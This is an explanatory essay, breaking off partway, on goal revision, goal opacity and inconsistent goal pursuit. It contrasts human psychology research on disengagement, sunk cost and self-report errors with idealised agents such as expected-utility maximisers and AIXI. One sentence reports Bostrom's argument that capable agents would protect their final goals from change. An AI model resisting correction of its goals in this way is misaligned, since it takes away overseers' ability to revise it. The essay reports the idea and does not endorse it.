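# Goal revision, goal opacity and inconsistent pursuit of goals in people and in models of general intelligence

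## What standard models of an intelligent agent assume about goals

A goal is a state of affairs that an agent acts to bring about. An agent is anything that acts in this way, such as a person, an animal, a company or some computer programs. Psychologists, economists, philosophers and computer scientists all explain behaviour by goals, but they describe goals very differently. The people psychologists study change their goals, misjudge them and fail to act on them. The idealised agents of decision theory and artificial intelligence (AI) usually have one fixed goal, and everything they do serves it. Researchers use these agents to reason about general intelligence, meaning broad, human-like ability, so it matters whether changing, misjudging and failing to act on goals are defects that a more capable agent would lack or come with general intelligence.

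An invented example shows goal revision, goal opacity and inconsistent pursuit in one person. Nora wants to be a doctor and also loves the cello. In her third year of studying medicine, she leaves for a conservatoire. She says she wants to make music for its own sake, but she turns down every group that plays without an audience and accepts every public concert. A wish for admiration, which she does not notice, explains these choices better than her own account does. Three weeks before an important audition, she spends her evenings watching television, although she still wants the place and thinks each evening that she ought to be practising.

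### Final goals and expected utility

A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it pursues because it serves another goal: Nora wanted to pass anatomy in order to become a doctor. Decision theorists express what an agent ultimately wants as a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, so that a higher number means the agent prefers it. An agent that is unsure what its acts will lead to should, on the standard theory, choose the act with the highest expected utility:

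$$EU(A) = \sum_{o \in O} P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

Here $A$ is an act, $O$ is the set of possible outcomes, $P_A(o)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ if the agent does $A$, and $U(o)$ is the utility of that outcome.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates the formula with a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. With the umbrella, the walker is dry but encumbered in any weather, which is worth 5. Without it, the walker is wet if it rains (worth 0) and dry and unencumbered if it does not (worth 10). Taking the umbrella therefore has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has $0.6 \times 0 + 0.4 \times 10 = 4$, so the walker should take it.

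If the utilities are instead 4 for dry but encumbered, 2 for wet and 8 for dry and free, the outcomes keep the same order, but the advice changes to leaving the umbrella, which now scores $0.6 \times 2 + 0.4 \times 8 = 4.4$ against 4 for taking it. The utilities must therefore represent how much better one outcome is than another, as well as which is better.

This is a theory of how people should choose. According to the same entry, it fails to predict how they do choose in many real situations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains that orthodox decision theory also sets aside questions about which desires are appropriate, so it doesn't assess whether a goal is worth having. For example, a wish to cure the sick and a wish for applause enter the formula in the same way.

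### Legg and Hutter's measure, and AIXI

The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter built this attitude into a definition of intelligence. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they compared psychologists' definitions and found a common idea, that an individual succeeds at something in surroundings it does not fully know. They summarized this idea as "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

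To make this exact, they let an agent and an environment take turns. The agent sends an action. The environment sends back an observation and a reward, a number from 0 to 1 that indicates how good the agent's situation is. In one of their examples a player guesses how many heads will show when two coins land, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins the best guess is always one. A player who notices after many rounds that the coins are biased will change the guess. Almost any game, puzzle or task fits this form, and the measure adds up an agent's success over all of them:

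$$\Upsilon(\pi) := \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives a probability for each possible next action.
- $\mu$ is one environment, a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward.
- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
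- $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect to collect in environment $\mu$.
- $K(\mu)$ is the complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight of that environment in the sum. Each extra bit halves it, so a 10-bit environment counts for 1/1024 and an 11-bit one for 1/2048.
- $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is the agent's universal intelligence.

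Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, gets a very low score because it excels in one complicated environment and fails nearly everywhere else. A crude program that tallies which actions have brought reward, and acts at random one time in ten, scores higher.

Nobody can compute $\Upsilon$ exactly, because no program can compute $K$ for every environment. Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data, but *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects that justification. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report co-written by Legg and Hutter, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) still use the measure to formalize the idea of intelligence beyond the human level, though they stress that they do not apply it literally.

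AIXI is the agent with the highest possible score. It exists only as mathematics. It treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about where it is, with simpler ones more probable at the start, and updates those probabilities as observations and rewards come in. Before each action it considers all the ways in which the future might go, and takes the action with the greatest expected reward over the long run. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) has a compact formula for this:

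$$\pi^*_{\xi}(h_{<t}) := \arg\max_{a} Q^*_{\xi}(h_{<t}, a)$$

Here $\xi$ is the weighted mixture of all the environments, $h_{<t}$ is the history before step $t$, and $Q^*_{\xi}$ is the reward the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ now and acts as well as possible afterwards. The expression $\arg\max_a$ gives the action with the highest expected reward.

AIXI is ideal only relative to its starting probabilities. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) cites an example in which AIXI starts out strongly believing that any departure from some arbitrary routine will bring zero reward forever. An agent with that belief may never learn to act well.

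### Where the assumptions about goals enter

The goal is fixed because the agent does not choose what is rewarded. Legg and Hutter write that "in a sense its goal is fixed", since the agent only maximises reward. They add that the goal is flexible in a broader sense, because the environment can give reward for winning a game or solving a puzzle, much as a trainer can use the same treats to teach a dog many tricks. AIXI can therefore revise its predictions about what brings reward, and its plans, but it cannot adopt a goal other than reward. More generally, Abel and Ho (2026) note in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that researchers in cognitive science and computer science typically take goals as fixed.

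Standard models also assume that the goal directly guides the agent's choices. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* distinguishes between a utility function that a programmer writes into a machine, which then calculates with it, and one that an observer writes down to summarise preferences an agent already has. Only the first kind steers the agent's choices, and AIXI's is of this kind. AIXI maximises the same reward that defines its success. It has no separate account of its own goal that could turn out to be wrong, so nothing in it corresponds to Nora's talk of music for its own sake.

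AIXI applies an $\arg\max$ at every step, so every action serves the goal. This includes its experiments. Genewein and colleagues point out that AIXI explores only where it expects the knowledge to increase its reward, and stops once it is certain enough. Using reward to represent a goal also assumes orderly preferences. Abel and Ho describe a 2023 theorem by Bowling and colleagues about rewards that depend only on the latest state. Such rewards can represent an agent's preferences between ways of behaving if and only if those preferences obey the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms of expected utility theory and one further condition about time. One of the axioms rules out preferring $A$ to $B$, $B$ to $C$ and $C$ to $A$.

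Unlike AIXI, the measure $\Upsilon$ applies to imperfect agents. In Legg and Hutter's formalism, the agent $\pi$ can be anything, even a human pressing keys, and one that misunderstands its task or wastes half its actions just gets a lower score. But an agent gets no credit for dropping a goal that was not worth having, because the environment alone determines what counts as success. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, call the underlying view the instrumentality thesis. On this view, intelligence is a means to whatever ends an agent has, and being good at working out which ends matter is a separate ability.

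### The orthogonality thesis

The best-known statement of how intelligence and goals relate is the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). It holds that, in principle, an agent of almost any intelligence could have almost any final goal. For example, a brilliant machine's only final goal could be to calculate the decimals of pi.

Bostrom's argument depends heavily on his definition of intelligence as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". This is instrumental intelligence, or skill at finding means to given goals. Bostrom leaves open whether an agent with a bizarre goal would be irrational in some richer sense. Critics object that two notions of intelligence are involved, and *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) examines this objection.

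Bostrom allows exceptions to the orthogonality thesis. A very simple system may lack the memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. Armstrong, who defends the thesis, calls it false if "taken literally" and restricts it to goals of manageable complexity that do not refer to the agent's own intelligence. Within those limits, he argues, the thesis is trivially true of any machine that calculates with a utility function written into it, because a programmer could replace the function and leave the planning machinery alone. He thinks the thesis needs further argument for neural networks and humans, which have no separate utility function.

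Armstrong also sets aside how an agent's goals and intelligence might vary over time, and claims only that certain combinations of the two can exist. So one can accept the thesis and still expect an agent's goals to change. Bostrom argues separately that capable agents would tend to protect their final goals from change, which he calls goal-content integrity.

### Three departures from the model

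Nora fits none of the three assumptions. Goal revision is a change in an agent's goals or in how it ranks them, which conflicts with the assumption that the goal is fixed. Nora revised her goals when she came to rank music above medicine.

Goal opacity is a mismatch between the goals an agent believes or says it has and the goals that explain its behaviour. It conflicts with direct guidance, at least if guidance means that the agent acts on the goal it thinks it has. *Goal Conflict in Designing an Autonomous Artificial System* (2017) notes, drawing on earlier psychological work, that a goal can influence people without their being aware of it. Nora's wish for admiration is a goal of this kind.

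Inconsistent pursuit means acting against a goal one still holds, or choosing in ways that no single stable ranking explains. Her evenings in front of the television are an example. Philosophers call this akrasia, because she watches intentionally while judging that practice would be better. An economist who infers preferences directly from choices would conclude that she preferred television, and would deny that anything had gone wrong. That interpretation keeps the model consistent with her behaviour by ignoring her own judgement about what would be better.

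The same evening could have other explanations. Nora may have given up on music (revision), or she may never have wanted the place and only think she does (opacity). One evening is not enough to tell which explanation is right. If she regrets the lost time, pays a friend to lock the television away and practises hard once it is gone, that is evidence of inconsistent pursuit. Relief at missing the audition would be evidence against it.

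Bostrom observes that people often seem happy to let their final goals drift, and suggests that this may be because they do not know precisely what those goals are. He adds that human goals can be inconsistent with one another.

### Four kinds of change

An agent can behave differently without any change in what it ultimately wants. If the walker has the original utilities but the chance of rain falls from 0.6 to 0.4, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 6, compared with 5 for taking it, so the walker leaves it. To show that an agent has revised its goals, one has to rule out this kind of change in beliefs, and it helps to distinguish four kinds of change.

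Reprioritisation, a change in the order of a person's priorities, is the mildest form of goal revision. Nora had always wanted both to practise medicine and to play the cello, and at twenty-one she began to put the cello first. In the formal model, some of her utilities have changed, but she still cares about the same things.

An agent can change its means without changing its final goal. If Nora had gone to the conservatoire because she had concluded that music therapy would relieve more suffering than surgery, she would have changed her plan but kept her final goal. She would also have kept it if admiration had been her only final goal from the start, since medicine and music would both have been ways to gain it. Standard models allow for such changes, and Bostrom expects any intelligent agent to change its subgoals routinely as it learns.

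A goal can also become more precise. Abel and Ho describe a runner who combines the goal of running the Boston marathon with the goal of avoiding injury, and so aims to run it uninjured. The runner still trains, but now lengthens the practice runs only gradually. The original goal alone ranked finishing healthy and finishing hurt equally, whereas the combined goal ranks finishing healthy higher. This suggests a rough test, which is that a more precise goal ranks some outcomes that the old one treated as equal and reverses none of the old preferences. Nora's change from "become a musician" to "become an orchestral cellist" passes this test as long as she had no earlier preference for some other kind of musical career. Rewording a goal is a smaller change still. An agent whose picture of the world changes may have to restate its old goal in new terms, as Bostrom mentions in a footnote, and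 two utility functions with different numbers can express the same preferences.

The largest change is a new final goal. Bostrom's example is a person who decides to have a child and predicts that they will come to value the child for its own sake, though they may not even like children at the time. He adds that the person may already have had a final goal of becoming someone who cares about another person in that way, or of living a parent's life, which the new attachment would serve.

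## How people reorder, abandon and replace their goals

People have many goals but can act on only a few at a time, so they need a way to decide which come first. The economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon proposed a mechanism in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (1967). He was replying to the psychologist Ulric Neisser, who had objected that human thinking begins in emotion and nearly always serves several motives at once, whereas the computer programs of the time did neither. Simon accepted this description of people and set out how a system that does one thing at a time could behave the same way.

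In Simon's account, the system works on one goal while others wait. It stops when it reaches the goal, has done well enough, runs out of time or has failed too often. An interrupt mechanism runs at the same time and detects needs that cannot wait. A loud noise, hunger or a worrying memory can interrupt the current work and put another goal first. Simon linked emotion closely to such interruptions. After the emergency, the system may return to its earlier goal.

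"Priority" can mean what someone attends to now, or what she would give up for something else. Simon's interruptions change only what she attends to. A student who leaves her desk because of a fire alarm, for example, does not value her degree any less. Reprioritisation, as a form of goal revision, is a change in what she would give up, and it is much harder to observe.

### Distance, expectancy and time

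Emergencies are rare, and most of the time people divide their attention between goals that are all moderately pressing. In *What to do?*, Schmidt and DeShon (2007) studied this with a scheduling task. Participants drew up class timetables for queues of students at two fictitious colleges, and the goal for each college was to clear its queue before time ran out. They could write only one student's timetable at a time, and new students joined the queues unpredictably, so they had to keep choosing which college to work on.

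Participants generally gave more time to the college with the longer queue, but as the deadline approached they began to favour the college whose queue they could still clear. Rewards also affected how they divided their time. Schmidt and DeShon found that when one task was about avoiding something bad and the other about gaining something good, progress on the avoidance task more strongly influenced where people put their time next.

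People appear to switch between competing goals depending on whether they think they can still achieve both. Schmidt and Dolis (2009), in *Something's Got to Give*, measured this expectation and found that it played a central role in which goal people pursued. People often worked on the goal that lagged behind while they thought they could reach both, but moved to the one closer to completion once they doubted it.

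Vancouver, Weinhardt and Schmidt (2010), in *A Formal, Computational Theory of Multiple-Goal Pursuit*, built a model that reproduces this pattern. The multiple-goal pursuit model gives each goal a score at each moment, and the person works on whichever goal scores highest. The score is the product of two quantities:

- Valence is the felt value of working on the goal now. It grows with the distance to the goal and with the goal's importance.
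- Expectancy is the felt chance of reaching the goal. It depends on whether the time available exceeds the time required.

Vancouver and his co-authors originally computed expectancy by simple subtraction, with a floor at zero. That implied that someone with exactly enough time would see no chance of success, when most people would probably call it an even bet. A later version therefore uses an S-shaped curve:

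$$E_k(t) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left[-\gamma\,(TA_k(t) - TR_k(t))\right]}$$

Here $k$ is the goal, $t$ is the current moment, $TA$ is the time available and $TR$ is the time required. $\gamma$ sets how sharply the person responds to the difference between $TA$ and $TR$. When the two are equal, expectancy is one half.

To illustrate the switch, suppose that 12 students are waiting at one college and 6 at the other, that each timetable takes a minute, and that $\gamma = 0.4$. With 30 minutes left, expectancy is close to 1 for both colleges, so the scores are about 12 and 6 and the longer queue takes priority. With 8 minutes left and the same queues, expectancy falls to 0.17 for the longer queue and 0.69 for the shorter one. The scores are now 2.0 and 4.1, so the shorter queue takes priority, although the two colleges matter just as much as before.

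### Two tasks with different deadlines

The 2010 model has an odd consequence. A nearer deadline lowers expectancy and does nothing else, so it can only make a goal less attractive. Yet people usually find that a deadline spurs them on. Ballard, Vancouver and Neal (2018), in *On the pursuit of multiple goals with different deadlines*, noticed that earlier studies could not have exposed the problem, because in all of them the competing goals had the same deadline. They added two terms to the model. The first lets valence depend on time pressure, the ratio of time required to time available:

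$$V_k(t) = \max\left[\kappa_{k1}\, d_k(t) + \kappa_{k2}\,\frac{TR_k(t)}{TA_k(t)},\ 0\right]$$

The second makes a goal count for less the further away its deadline is:

$$U_k(t) = \frac{V_k(t)\,E_k(t)}{1 + \Gamma\, TA_k(t)}$$

In these equations $d_k$ is the distance to the goal, the weights $\kappa_{k1}$ and $\kappa_{k2}$ set how much distance and time pressure matter, and $\Gamma$ is the strength of the discounting. Setting $\kappa_{k2}$ and $\Gamma$ to zero gives the older model. Ballard and his co-authors call $U_k$ the expected utility of working on a goal. It is a momentary score for an activity, unlike $U(o)$ in decision theory, which is the value of an outcome.

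Their participants each ran a simulated farm with two crops that needed to reach 180 cm by the end of their growing seasons. Participants could water only one crop a week, and each watering added 6 cm on average. In one combination from the first experiment, barley was 60 cm short with 20 weeks left, and corn was 90 cm short with 30 weeks left. The calculation below uses this combination with $\gamma = 0.4$ and $\Gamma = 0.1$, values chosen here for illustration.

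| | Barley | Corn |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to target | 60 cm | 90 cm |
| Time available | 20 weeks | 30 weeks |
| Time required | 10 weeks | 15 weeks |
| Time pressure | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Expectancy | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Score from distance, no discounting | 58.9 | 89.8 |
| Score from time pressure, with discounting | 0.164 | 0.125 |

The two scores are on different scales, so they can be compared only within a row. If distance sets the valence and there is no discounting, the farmer waters the corn, which has further to grow. With time pressure and discounting, both crops are equally pressing, and the farmer waters the barley because its deadline is closer.

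Now suppose the barley is 150 cm short with 10 weeks left. It needs 25 weeks of watering, so its time pressure rises to 2.5, but its expectancy falls to about 0.002. Its score is 0.003, so the farmer abandons the barley for the corn.

Ballard and colleagues ran four experiments with a total of 178 undergraduates. In the first, 48 participants worked through 25 combinations of deadline and starting crop height, twice each. They generally favoured the crop with the shorter deadline. This preference weakened as that crop's distance from its target grew, and reversed slightly at 150 cm, probably because participants were giving up on a crop they could not save.

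In that experiment a shorter deadline also meant more time pressure, so either of the new terms could have explained the result. To separate them, the experimenters adjusted how fast the crop grew in the second experiment so that time pressure stayed constant. People still favoured shorter deadlines, which points to discounting. The third experiment varied time pressure separately from the deadline. When deadlines were short, people attended most to a crop under moderate pressure and less to one that was safe or hopeless. The fourth varied deadline, distance and time pressure together, and shorter deadlines again attracted more attention. Across all four experiments, the model with both new terms best described 123 of the 178 participants, and the older model best described 15.

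This is good evidence about one task, in which students watered imaginary crops to reach targets that an experimenter had set. People may use a cruder rule under other conditions. In *Pursuing Multiple Goals under Time Pressure*, Alister, Ballard and Herbert (2021) found that participants with little time to think tended to base their choices on the deadlines alone.

Louro, Pieters and Zeelenberg (2007), in *Dynamics of multiple-goal pursuit*, studied goals that people had chosen for themselves. They used two experiments and a diary study of dieters to examine when people try harder, coast, give up or turn to something else. This depended on how people felt about their recent progress and how close they were to the goal. Feeling good about progress led people to try harder when the goal was distant, but to ease off and attend to other things when it was close.

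None of these studies shows that anyone's final goals changed. In the multiple-goal pursuit model, the importance of each goal stays constant, and attention shifts because the distance to each goal and the time left change. An agent with one fixed utility function would also switch between tasks as its circumstances changed. In *Departures From Optimality When Pursuing Multiple Approach or Avoidance Goals*, Ballard, Yeo and colleagues (2016) calculated which goal such an agent would put first at each stage to maximise expected value, and used this as a benchmark. They predicted that people seeking gains would be too cautious, favouring the goal in the better position more often than the agent would. People may switch at the wrong moments, but switching itself is consistent with the standard model. At most, the studies show reprioritisation in the weak sense that people attend to their goals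 in a different order.

The models also leave out the higher-level motivations, such as values and identities, that a deeper reordering of goals would involve. *The Development and Validation of a Hierarchical Multiple-Goal Pursuit Model* (2019), a doctoral dissertation, points out that dynamic theories of goal pursuit had not yet incorporated them. A model of Nora's week could explain why she practises the cello on Tuesday and revises anatomy on Wednesday, but it would take as given how important music and medicine are to her, which is what changed when she decided to leave medicine.

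### Raising and lowering the target

People can also keep a goal but raise or lower their target. Theobald and colleagues (2025), in *How much do people revise their goals*, reviewed 28 studies and found that people raise their targets after success and lower them after failure. Larger gaps between target and performance predicted larger revisions, with a correlation of 0.51. Much of the effect seems to come from changes in self-efficacy, a person's belief in their own ability to do the task.

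Suppose a student aims for a mark of 80, gets 65 and aims for 70 next time. If she wants good marks to get into a particular course, she has changed a subgoal, and the new target may help her pace herself better. If she cares about marks for their own sake, she still prefers 80 to 70 and has only changed what she will count as success. Either way, the lower target is weak evidence that she has revised what she ultimately wants, because an agent with fixed goals could also lower its target after learning the same thing about its ability.

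### Commitment and the action crisis

If people compared all their goals every minute, they would finish very little. Heinz Heckhausen and Peter Gollwitzer proposed in 1987 that commitment prevents this constant comparison. They named their theory the Rubicon model, after the river that Julius Caesar crossed knowing that he could not turn back. Before committing, a person weighs their wishes and tries to judge fairly how desirable and feasible each one is. Choosing one turns it into a goal. The person then plans how to carry it out, acts, and finally evaluates the result.

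The choice also changes how the person thinks. People are open to evidence on both sides until they decide, and then they attend to when, where and how to act, and take a more partial and optimistic view of the goal. While this lasts, a person looks rather like the agents of the standard model, with a goal that guides planning and is not under review.

In one study of planning, Gollwitzer asked students to complete a project over the Christmas break. About two-thirds of those who had decided when and where to start finished it, while most of those without such a plan did not. This supports the idea that choosing a goal and planning how to pursue it are separate steps. It doesn't show that people stop reconsidering a goal once they have chosen it, and critics of the Rubicon model argue that people often do reconsider.

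Later researchers called one kind of reconsideration an action crisis, in which someone who has committed to a goal is torn between carrying on and letting go. Setbacks accumulate, the person loses heart, and they start weighing the goal's costs and benefits again. Riddell, Sedikides and colleagues (2025), in *A meta-analytic review and conceptual model of the antecedents and outcomes*, pooled seven results on action crises, covering 3,128 people. The correlation between being in a crisis and disengaging from the goal was 0.36, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.21 to 0.55. That is a fairly strong association for this literature, but many people still keep their goal after a crisis.

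An action crisis puts a particular goal back into question, but it can lead to different kinds of change. A medical student in an action crisis might transfer to nursing because she still wants to care for the sick, which would be a change of means. She might stay in medicine but put her family first, which would be reprioritisation. Or she might find that she no longer cares about medicine or about caring for the sick. A questionnaire that records only whether she has given up medical school would not distinguish the transfer to nursing from the loss of interest.

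### Letting go and starting again

Disengaging from a goal means withdrawing both effort and commitment, but people sometimes withdraw only one. Someone may stop looking for a partner and turn to self-improvement, yet still be committed to finding a partner months or years later. An employee may keep working on a project after losing all interest in it. Theories of goal adjustment predict that partial disengagement of either kind will harm wellbeing.

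Carsten Wrosch and colleagues argued in 2003 that giving up a goal (disengagement) should be treated separately from adopting a new one (reengagement). Giving up an impossible goal spares a person further failure but does not give them a new purpose. If Wrosch and colleagues are right, the two should have different effects, and people who are good at giving up goals may be bad at adopting new ones.

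Riddell and colleagues tested this on the largest body of evidence so far, 1,421 effect sizes from 235 studies. The table gives their average correlations for wellbeing (such as life satisfaction and a sense of purpose) and illbeing (such as depression and anxiety). It also includes flexibility, a general readiness to adapt one's goals to circumstances.

| | Wellbeing | Illbeing |
|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | −0.03 (not significant) | −0.12 |
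| Reengagement | 0.26 | −0.21 |
| Flexibility | 0.33 | −0.27 |

The pattern fits Wrosch's distinction. People who let go of goals more readily report slightly less distress but no more happiness, whereas those who take up new goals report less distress and more happiness. The correlations are modest, with −0.12 accounting for about 1.4% of the variation between people and 0.26 for about 7%. When Riddell and colleagues kept only the longitudinal and experimental studies, the correlation between disengagement and illbeing was still −0.12, and the correlation between reengagement and wellbeing was 0.29.

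Disengagement from goals also correlated with impairment, meaning poorer physical or social functioning (r = 0.16), which seems to count against the view that letting go is healthy. Giving up goals may leave people without purpose, but it seems at least as likely that illness forces people to give them up. The association did not appear in the longitudinal and experimental studies.

Problems with the goal itself are the main predictors of disengagement. Obstacles, threats and doubts had an average correlation of 0.14 with disengagement, and sources of support for the goal had one of −0.13. Feedback that a goal did not suit the person had a much larger correlation, 0.45, but this estimate is based on only three results and its confidence interval runs from 0.06 to 0.91. Mood did not reliably predict disengagement, although optimism predicted taking up a new goal (0.41).

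Having something else to do also helps people let go of a goal. *You have to let go sometimes*, a review of research on disengagement, describes an experiment by Aspinwall and Richter with anagrams that had no solution. Optimistic participants with a strong sense of mastery gave up on them sooner if there was another task to move to. According to the review, people also find subgoals easier to drop than higher-level goals, at least when the subgoal is not tightly bound to the higher one. This is consistent with the idea that people often give up a means to protect an end.

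Riddell and colleagues found that reengagement was positively correlated both with things that help a goal along (0.20) and with things that get in its way (0.11). They suggest that this puzzling result arose because the studies mixed goals at different levels. For example, a runner may give up running because of an injury, and take up swimming because she is still strongly committed to keeping fit. Both the obstacle to her lower-level goal (running) and her commitment to the higher-level one (fitness) lead her to take up swimming.

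On their definition, a person can reengage by finding another means to the same higher goal, adopting a new higher goal, or pursuing a reduced version of the original. Swimming instead of running is a change of means, while cutting a run from ten kilometres to five is usually a lower target for the same activity. A new higher goal may be a new final goal, or it may serve a goal that is higher still. For example, someone who leaves medicine for teaching could still be acting on the wish to be useful that led them to medicine. Riddell and colleagues say a key limitation of the literature is that studies often don't make clear which level of goal they are measuring. Hundreds of studies of people "changing their goals" are therefore compatible with those people's final goals staying the same.

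Reliance on self-report makes this worse. The relevant part of Wrosch's Goal Adjustment Scale supplies 64% of the effects for disengagement and 77% for reengagement. The scale asks people how they generally respond when they have to stop pursuing an important goal, for instance whether they find it easy to reduce their effort, so it measures their view of their own habits. Someone who still holds on to an ambition years after they stopped pursuing it may sincerely describe themselves as good at letting go. Cheerful people may also answer positively about both their goals and their wellbeing, so some of the correlation could come from how people answer questionnaires.

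Only about 36% of the studies were longitudinal or experimental, most samples came from Western countries, and results varied widely between studies. Riddell and colleagues also found signs of publication bias and rated the evidence as a whole low to moderate. I would therefore rely only on the signs and rough order of the numbers in the table.

### Holding on too long

People often persist with a goal when they would do better to let it go. In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (1985), Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer had a university theatre sell season tickets at full price to some customers and at a discount to others, chosen at random. Those who had paid full price went to more plays in the first half of the season. The money was gone whether they attended or not, so it gave them no reason to go.

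In *Goal commitment is supported by vmPFC through selective attention* (2024), Eleanor Holton and colleagues had participants build up progress towards a goal over a series of decisions. At each step, participants could persist or switch to a better alternative, but switching meant losing their progress. They tended to persist even when they would have done better to switch. While pursuing a goal, they became less sensitive to the value of the alternatives but still noticed changes in the value of the goal itself. In a separate task, goal-related things drew the most attention from the participants who persisted most.

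Brain scans of 30 healthy people linked both tendencies to activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), an area behind the forehead involved in valuing options. The researchers then tested 26 patients with brain lesions. Damage to the vmPFC made people less committed to their current goal, so they did better at the task. This is stronger evidence than the scans alone because it suggests that the area contributes to over-persistence, rather than just being active at the same time.

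The finding suggests a possible mechanism for the Rubicon model. Committed people may keep to a goal because they no longer notice much of the value of the alternatives, rather than because they weigh the alternatives and reject them. The finding also complicates the idea that people revise their goals as circumstances require, since someone absorbed in a failing project may need a long run of setbacks before they even consider stopping.

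Whether this tendency to ignore alternatives is a flaw depends on the setting. Holton's task had a correct answer because the experimenters controlled the rewards. Outside the laboratory, reconsidering takes time, abandoned work is often worthless, and a goal that looks bad this month may recover. The tendency could therefore help people on average and still lead to worse results in an experiment that rewards switching. Designers of artificial agents face the same trade-off when they decide how often an agent should reconsider. In a Curtin University announcement of the meta-analysis, Riddell said the next step is to find out when people should stick with a goal and when they should change course.

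People in these experiments persisted too long with a means to their goal. Theatregoers wanted an enjoyable evening and Holton's participants wanted a good score, and both groups stuck with a poor way of getting it. *Quantifying the psychological value of goal achievement* reports that people may put in more effort for less money in order to reach a goal. Reaching it seems to be worth something to them apart from the payment. A target that began as a means of earning money could therefore become something people want for its own sake, within a single session. But a wish to look competent, which the participants already had, would explain the extra effort equally well.

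### Goals that nobody could assess beforehand

The clearest candidates for new final goals come from philosophy. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul considers experiences that a person must have to know what they are like, and that also change what the person most cares about. Her best-known example is having a first child. She also imagines being offered the chance to become a vampire. Existing vampires all say that they love it and would never go back, but they are judging by the tastes they have as vampires.

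Such choices cause two difficulties for the expected utility formula. First, someone deciding whether to have a child needs a number $U(o)$ for the outcome in which she is a parent. If the value of that outcome depends on what it is like for her, and she cannot know what it is like, she has no basis for the number. Second, even if she had a number, the experience may replace her utility function, and the formula contains only one $U$. The act that looks best by her present values may look worst by the values she has afterwards.

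Someone deciding whether to have a child could ask parents about their experience or look up surveys of how satisfied they are. Paul does not deny that this is evidence, but she objects that someone who decides on it alone has stopped choosing by her own view of what her life would be like. Paul suggests that people can instead choose for the sake of discovery, by asking whether they want to find out who they would become. That makes the choice rational again, though only for people who value that kind of discovery.

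In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew argues that a person who does not know what she will value can still calculate expected value by treating her future utilities as one more thing she is uncertain about. Suppose she thinks there is a 0.7 chance that parenthood would be worth 9 to her and a 0.3 chance that it would be worth 2, while remaining childless is worth 6. The expected value of having a child is then $0.7 \times 9 + 0.3 \times 2 = 6.9$, so she should have one.

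This approach deals reasonably well with her uncertainty about what she would value, but it is less clear that it deals with the change in her values. The 9 and the 2 are values she would have afterwards, and by her present values a parent's life might be worth 3. She has to decide how much weight to give each set of values, and she can't use either set to decide this without favouring it. There is also a technical problem, because a 9 on her future scale and a 6 on her present one can be compared only if there is a common scale. Pettigrew offers ways of handling both problems, but they require judgements that go beyond the standard theory.

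Paul's argument concerns how someone could rationally choose such a change, not how often people undergo one. New parents' devotion to a child is not enough to establish a new final goal because, as Bostrom noted, the child may serve an older wish to live a parent's life. Establishing a new final goal would require cases in which the attachment persists even though the older wish is unsatisfied. A father who is disappointed by family life but remains just as devoted to his daughter is better evidence of a new final goal than a father who enjoys it.

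## How people misidentify their own goals

Most research on giving up and adopting goals relies on what people say about themselves, which can be wrong in several ways. Suppose Nora turns down a quartet that never performs. She says the other players were too weak, but she would have joined them if they had given concerts, so she is wrong about why she refused. She is also wrong about her motives when she says she plays for the music's sake rather than for admiration. Finally, she is sure that a place in an orchestra will make her happy, and she may be wrong about that too.

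These mistakes can occur separately. Someone can know that she craves admiration and still misjudge why she took a particular job, or know what she wants and be wrong about how it will feel to get it. Strictly speaking, goal opacity is only the mistake about what one wants. The best-known experiments mostly concern mistakes about why people acted, so they support goal opacity less directly than people often assume.

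### Explaining one's own choices

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements and choices. In one of their studies, 52 passers-by judged the quality of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but people preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. When the interviewers asked for reasons, nobody mentioned position. When they asked about position directly, virtually everyone denied that it had affected their choice.

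Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people answer such questions using theories about what usually causes what. For example, people cite the knit of the stockings rather than their place on the table because a fine knit is a plausible reason for liking stockings. If this is right, an outsider with the same theories should give the same answers. To test this, Nisbett and Nancy Bellows had participants read a job applicant's file and judge her on four qualities. They varied five details, such as whether she was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee at her interview. Participants then said how each detail had affected their judgements, while observers who had not seen the file guessed what the effects would be.

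| Judgement | Correlation of participants' reports with true effects | Correlation of participants' reports with observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

Participants' reports were accurate for the judgement of intelligence, where everyone knows what ought to count, but the observers' guesses were just as accurate. For the other three judgements, participants' reports were nearly useless but still resembled the observers' guesses. However, each correlation compares group averages for only five details, and critics who reanalysed the data found clear evidence that participants had some access to their own reasoning.

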